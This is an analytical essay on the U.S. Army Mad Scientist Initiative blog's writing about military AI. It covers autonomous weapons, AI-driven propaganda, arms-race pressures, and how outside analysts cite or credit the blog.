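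One of the podcast's hosts supported Bailey's caution, saying that the staff had often asked AI tools for an analysis with sources, followed the links and found that the sources did not exist. The host said that ChatGPT was often wrong and very confident about its mistakes, but that the staff also used AI to help write their analysis. This is roughly what Bailey recommends, since a person who checks the links can catch an error before it does harm.

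Those remarks, like Bailey's phrase "oracles in a box", describe the models of mid-2025. He noted that they were already starting to carry out tasks on the internet. His worry about control becomes more pressing as they do more of this, because an error can spread before anyone looks at the work.

Bias is harder to catch than an invented source, because no broken link reveals it. The blog ran a post titled "Bias and Machine Learning" (82) in 2018, and Bailey wants the problem fixed before people turn to the long-term dangers of superintelligence. A system trained on biased data will make biased decisions. If an army trained a model on its past raids to predict where insurgents hide, the model would partly learn where patrols had chosen to look. Sending more patrols to those places would then produce more data that seemed to confirm its predictions.

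The blog's earlier treatment of ChatGPT was more playful. In May 2023 the staff interviewed the chatbot as a podcast guest named "Chatty Cathy". The editors promised that The Convergence's *Chatty Cathy, Open the Pod Bay Doors* would cover "her" thoughts on technology, with the pronoun in quotation marks. They opened with the chatbot's prediction of "autonomous weapons systems that can make decisions in real time". A language model learns from what people have written, so the prediction was poor independent evidence about the future of war and mostly showed how common the idea had become by 2023.

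One source of that idea was "hyperwar", a term retired Marine general John Allen and technology executive Amir Husain used for war waged at machine speed. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their picture of autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace without waiting for human decisions. Husain ran an AI company, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast. The blog expressed some doubt about the term in "On Hype and Hyperwar" (134), but still used it later in "Are We Ready for the Post-Digital Hyper-War?" (373).

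### Propaganda at machine speed

Bailey expects AI to cause an "epistemic crisis", in which people can no longer tell truth from falsehood, before it causes anything worse. The blog had published a detailed version of this fear seven years earlier. Telley (2018), an Army information operations officer, argued in *Influence at Machine Speed* (post 55) that an adversary could combine three existing tools. A system could use data from social media, payments and phones to predict what would influence a particular person. Software that already wrote sports reports could produce the text, accompanied by fake video. Networks of automated accounts would deliver the material. Telley compared the *New York Times*'s roughly 300 tweets a day with 25,000 from Russia's Internet Research Agency.

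In their introduction, the editors ranked AI-driven influence as a more pressing strategic threat than killer robots or a nuclear war escalated by algorithms. Telley's figures, including the count of 25,000 tweets, do not support so strong a claim, because they measure how much the Russians posted and not whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

The technology in the post is now dated. Telley described the Russian accounts of 2018 as "low-tech curators" that collected and displayed material. Language models have since made it easy to write new text for each audience, so the second of his tools is now far more powerful. The source of the danger may have shifted too. In *AI Propaganda Factories*, Olejnik (2025) argues that large commercial services such as ChatGPT are poorly suited to long covert campaigns, because the companies that run them can detect an operation and shut it down. Olejnik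 is more concerned about individuals and other small actors, who can run a model on a private computer without a company monitoring them.

Bailey objects to what the United States might do with autonomous weapons, while Telley was worried about threats from other countries or groups. In *The Influence Machine*, a briefing for the Joint Staff two months after the post, Telley (2018) responded to that threat by calling for American AI tools that could spread messages as virally as an adversary's. US Special Operations Command later sought a contractor to supply similar tools, AI agents that would "increase the scale of influence operations", according to a report in The Intercept quoted in Wynne's *The U.S. hopes to carry out AI-generated propaganda campaigns*.

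### Rivals and treaties

The same reasoning leads to the main reply to Bailey, that restraint will leave the Army behind less scrupulous opponents. In July 2025, a month before Bailey's interview, the editors of the Army Mad Scientist Initiative's *The Convergence* accompanied an episode with a quotation from a War on the Rocks article on AI agents that would work out responses to a crisis in seconds. The article predicted that the advantage of moving first would be "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare". The episode's guest, Jonathan Pan, runs a company that sells decision software for Army brigades. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, expressed a similar view in remarks carried by the military's media service, DVIDS (2026), promising to win the race by building an "AI-first warfighting force across all domains".

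Others question whether human judgment deserves its special status. An article in the Army War College's online journal, War Room (2025), calls the superiority of human intuition a "dangerous assumption" that the facts do not justify. The article argues that the belief could be self-fulfilling, because an army that thinks machines can never match human intuition will not invest in machines that might.

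Bailey concedes much of this. He says that speed is the whole point of military AI, and he could accept many of the agents in the War on the Rocks article because they would leave the final choice to people. His moral objection also does not depend on human intuition being better. The disagreement is about weapons that choose people as targets. A system that shoots down uncrewed drones does not decide whether anyone lives, so an army could automate much of its air defense and still respect Bailey's objection.

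Requiring human approval is hard to defend when a rival's machines can find and kill soldiers faster than any weapon that waits for it. Bailey thinks that competition creates a "perverse incentive" to build such systems, and that the United States may follow, though he does not want it to. He has no unilateral solution and would prefer a global agreement on the military use of AI, like the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but he is pessimistic about getting one. He points out that nobody can buy uranium on the street, whereas anyone with enough money can rent the computing power to train a model. Governments might be able to control advanced chips or large data centers instead.

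A UN group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Even binding rules would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it needs human approval to fire, and its owner could remove that requirement with a software update.

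## How outside analysts cite the blog

Outside analysts seem to make little use of the blog's posts on AI and autonomy. Four works on military AI come from readers the blog might hope to reach: a report for Congress, an Australian Defence College paper, a professional society's reading list and a study of AI in cognitive warfare. None is confirmed to cite a post, and only the cognitive warfare study possibly does. The sample is small, and other works may cite the blog, perhaps theses by officers at the Army's own colleges. But when the report for Congress and the Australian paper cite people the initiative has honoured as "mad scientists", they cite them through other publications.

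### Familiar authors, other outlets

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, updated in November 2018, covers many of the same topics as the blog, but none of its first 136 notes refers to the blog. The blog had already published Bendett's post on the Uran-9's poor performance in Syria, but the report cites Jane's and C4ISRNET on the Uran-9. It also cites Bendett, but for a Defense One article on how the Russian military was organising to develop AI.

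Bendett's post would have been a sound source. He is a specialist in Russian military robots, and the post relays what a Russian researcher told a Russian conference. The blog's disclaimer does not weaken the post, because it makes no claim about American policy, but the post's age does. *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (Bendett, 2024) described a growing number of ground robots used for assault, supply and medical evacuation, so the 2018 post is years out of date on the current state of Russian robotics. An article in War on the Rocks also cautioned that many Russian projects were still in testing, and that studying them mainly showed how Russia imagined future war. Posts about such projects are therefore better evidence of plans and test results than of what Russia can do in combat.

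*Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (Layton, 2021), which proposes ways to use AI in fighting at sea, on land and in the air, lists nothing from the Mad Scientist Laboratory in its bibliography entries from D to S. The bibliography does list an article by Margarita Konaev and Bendett in War on the Rocks, and one on swarming sea mines by Zachary Kallenborn, published by the Center for International Maritime Security. The paper's main idea is "find and fool", meaning that AI can pick out hidden objects in a cluttered scene faster and better than people can, but an enemy can deceive it.

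Layton cited informal sources, including posts on two research institutes' blogs and an article on the self-publishing site Medium, so the blog's informality probably doesn't explain why it wasn't cited. It is more likely that the same specialists write for several outlets and that analysts find their work first in the better-known ones. If so, the blog's contributors may reach a wide audience without the blog getting any credit.

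Prestige is a weaker explanation for the absence of the blog's posts from the list that the Military Operations Research Society (MORS, 2021) recommended for a workshop on AI and autonomy. Of its 56 numbered items, 16 are from *Wired*, and the others include a cartoon and an article about Disney's walking robots. The compilers were clearly open to light reading, so they may not have known the blog or thought of it.

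*Conscious Advantage*, a paper on using AI in cognitive warfare and intelligence, may cite the blog. Its reference list includes "A Call for a New Red Teaming Paradigm", dated 2021 and credited to the U.S. Army Mad Scientist Initiative. Red teaming means having people play the enemy to find flaws in a plan. The entry does not establish that the item was a blog post, so the citation is unconfirmed.

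The entry shows how a guest's opinion could come to look like the Army's. If an outside contributor wrote the piece, crediting it to the initiative would hide that person's name. No outside author is confirmed to have made this mistake with a post on AI, but a writer who copied only the site's name into a footnote would make it without noticing.

### Finding out what the Army thinks

The congressional researchers used safer sources for the Army's views: the robotics strategy that TRADOC published in March 2017, the Army directive on its AI task force, official briefings and meetings with Army staff. A guest post cannot replace any of these because the disclaimer means that a reader needs separate evidence that the Army agrees, even when an officer wrote the post.

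Layton was less careful on this point. He wrote that the US Army "has determined" that a force with AI has about ten times the combat power of one without it. His source was a Breaking Defense article about a wargame. A wargame's result depends on what its designers assume the machines can do, and the Army may run a game to explore an idea without adopting the result. Layton should have presented the figure as the result of a wargame. A reader could make the same mistake with the blog, which publishes fiction, guest essays and staff analysis together.

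### "Mad Scientist" as a credential

Outside institutions use the initiative's name to introduce experts. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) describes Kallenborn, then a policy fellow there, as "an officially proclaimed U.S. Army 'Mad Scientist'". The university used the label again in *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023), explaining that it meant belonging to a network of experts on advanced warfare. The Washington think tank CSIS calls Bendett an "honorary 'mad scientist'" in its profile *Samuel Bendett*.

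The title is good evidence that the initiative valued someone's contribution but weak evidence that the Army shares that person's views, and the word "officially" could mislead readers about this. The Convergence also applies the title to a former deputy secretary of defense, so its holders range from academics to former senior Pentagon officials. An editor deciding whether to trust Kallenborn on drone swarms or Bendett on Russian robots would learn more from their published research than from the title.

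### Keeley's objection to "evolve"

The clearest outside criticism concerns the initiative's assumptions and does not cite a blog post. Tom Keeley wrote *A Revolution in Military Affairs (RMA) versus “Evolution”* for Small Wars Journal in response to a Mad Scientist call for papers on megacities. The article is undated, but the latest dated event in it is from 2015, so he probably wrote it before the blog began.

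Keeley objected that the call repeatedly used the word "evolve". He thought it encouraged readers to expect the operational environment to change in small steps, as equipment became smaller, cheaper and faster. He pointed to earlier breaks in warfare, such as the moves from clubs to bows and from bows to guns, and the arrival of radar, aircraft and ballistic missiles. He wrote that a futurist who extended the trends of an earlier age might have recommended better and better bows. Keeley preferred to choose a point in the future and work out which obstacles stood in the way.

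Keeley chose a future in which machines make decisions in battle without waiting for people. Humans would write the policies beforehand, and the machines would apply them as conditions changed. Keeley thought this easier than it sounded because a war machine does not need all of human intelligence. A pilot, for example, has only a few controls and limited choices. Keeley sorted decisions into three types: whether to act, which option to choose, and how much of a resource to commit. More complex decisions would combine these.

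Keeley blamed the slow progress of automation on the tools. In ordinary programming, a military expert has to explain a problem to a software engineer, and some of the meaning is lost. Neural networks take a long time to train, may need complete retraining when engineers add a sensor, and make decisions that are hard to explain. Keeley proposed Knowledge Enhanced Electronic Logic (KEEL), a technology he was promoting for his company. Experts would use a graphical tool to set the importance of each factor, with taller bars for more important ones, and the tool would turn the result into code.

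An officer writing a policy for an armed drone might use one bar to weight the threat a vehicle poses, another for the value of destroying it and a third for the risk to civilians nearby. The drone would weigh these factors as its sensors detected changes. Afterwards, investigators could see which factor had decided the outcome and who had set its weight. Keeley called such policies "100% auditable" and argued that they kept humans in control, even though no human would approve the shot.

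This would answer part of Bailey's complaint about black boxes, but it would not solve the problem of unforeseen cases. If the officer never thought to include the markings on an ambulance, the drone's policy would not account for them. Keeley expected people to review each mission and correct the policy, but the correction would come too late for the patient in that ambulance. SYNTHComm has the same problem, since it also relies on people setting the right limits in advance.

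Joel Lawton replied for the initiative in the comments. He explained that Keeley had tailored the article to his own company because the initiative was looking for concepts, capabilities and new technologies that could help the Army in large cities. He listed what the Army wanted to know, including how to gather intelligence in a megacity, move through it, protect soldiers there and train for it. He did not defend the assumption of gradual change, and he himself described the initiative as exploring "the evolution of the Operational Environment" through 2040. Another commenter asked whether Keeley had paid for "this advertisement".

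The jibe was a fair comment on the article's motive. Keeley said a 13-year-old had learned to use KEEL within hours, which shows the tool is easy to learn but not that its decisions would work against an enemy. He offered no combat trial or comparison with other software. But a commercial motive does not make the objection to "evolve" wrong, and Lawton did not answer it. "Evolution" can include sudden change, so the word alone is weak evidence of what the initiative assumed. The objection applies more directly to TRADOC's 2024 pamphlet, which assumed that revolutionary technological change in large-scale combat was unlikely before 2034.

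Keeley was partly right. He saw that hobbyists had made drones cheap and that small, disposable machines could change a war, as they have in Ukraine. He was less perceptive about neural networks, which have since become the basis of the language models the Pentagon is adopting. For ground robots, terrain is a more basic obstacle to replacing soldiers than decision-making, which he treated as the main one. RAND explains that most ground robots still use wheels or tracks because these are simple, cheap and easy to repair. Better decision software will not help a wheeled robot cross rubble in cities, which were the subject of the call for papers.

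### From citation to influence

A post can be cited often without changing anything the Army does. Showing influence would require a document that links a post to a particular decision, such as a purchase, a rule or a change in training, and gives some reason to think the Army would otherwise have decided differently. No such document is known for the posts on AI and autonomy.

The initiative's description on Small Wars Journal says that through Mad Scientist the Army "helps shape future land operations" as a "thought leader", but it doesn't name any operation, policy or weapon that the initiative changed. The office also depends on Army funding, which gives it a reason to present its work as useful.

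The Army made a more specific claim in 2018, that the initiative's 2017 conferences helped develop its robotics and autonomy strategy, but the dates cast some doubt on it. According to the U.S. Army's *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots*, the Army released the strategy while the initiative's conference on robotics and AI was meeting. Lieutenant General Kevin Mangum, TRADOC's deputy commander, told the audience he hoped to learn more from industry and scientists. The conference's technical report is dated 5 June 2017, about three months after the strategy. Planners may have spoken to some participants beforehand, and the conferences may have affected how the Army carried out the strategy, but they could hardly have shaped its text. The blog did not shape the text either, because it began eight months after the strategy's release.

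On the U.S. Army Mad Scientist Initiative's *Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* page, the technical report had 2,445 downloads and a talk on drone swarms had 445. These figures show interest, but not who downloaded the files, whether they read them or what they did next. They are also little evidence of interest in the blog, because the files came from a conference.

The 2018 crowdsourcing exercise on AI is a better place to look for influence, because the U.S. Army Mad Scientist Initiative intended some of the ideas for Army wargames. Records of those games could show whether the designers used any of the ideas and whether the results affected a later decision. The initiative's own account covers only how it collected and sorted the ideas. It is good evidence that the blog gave outsiders a way to reach Army planners, but it does not show whether the planners acted on what they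 heard.
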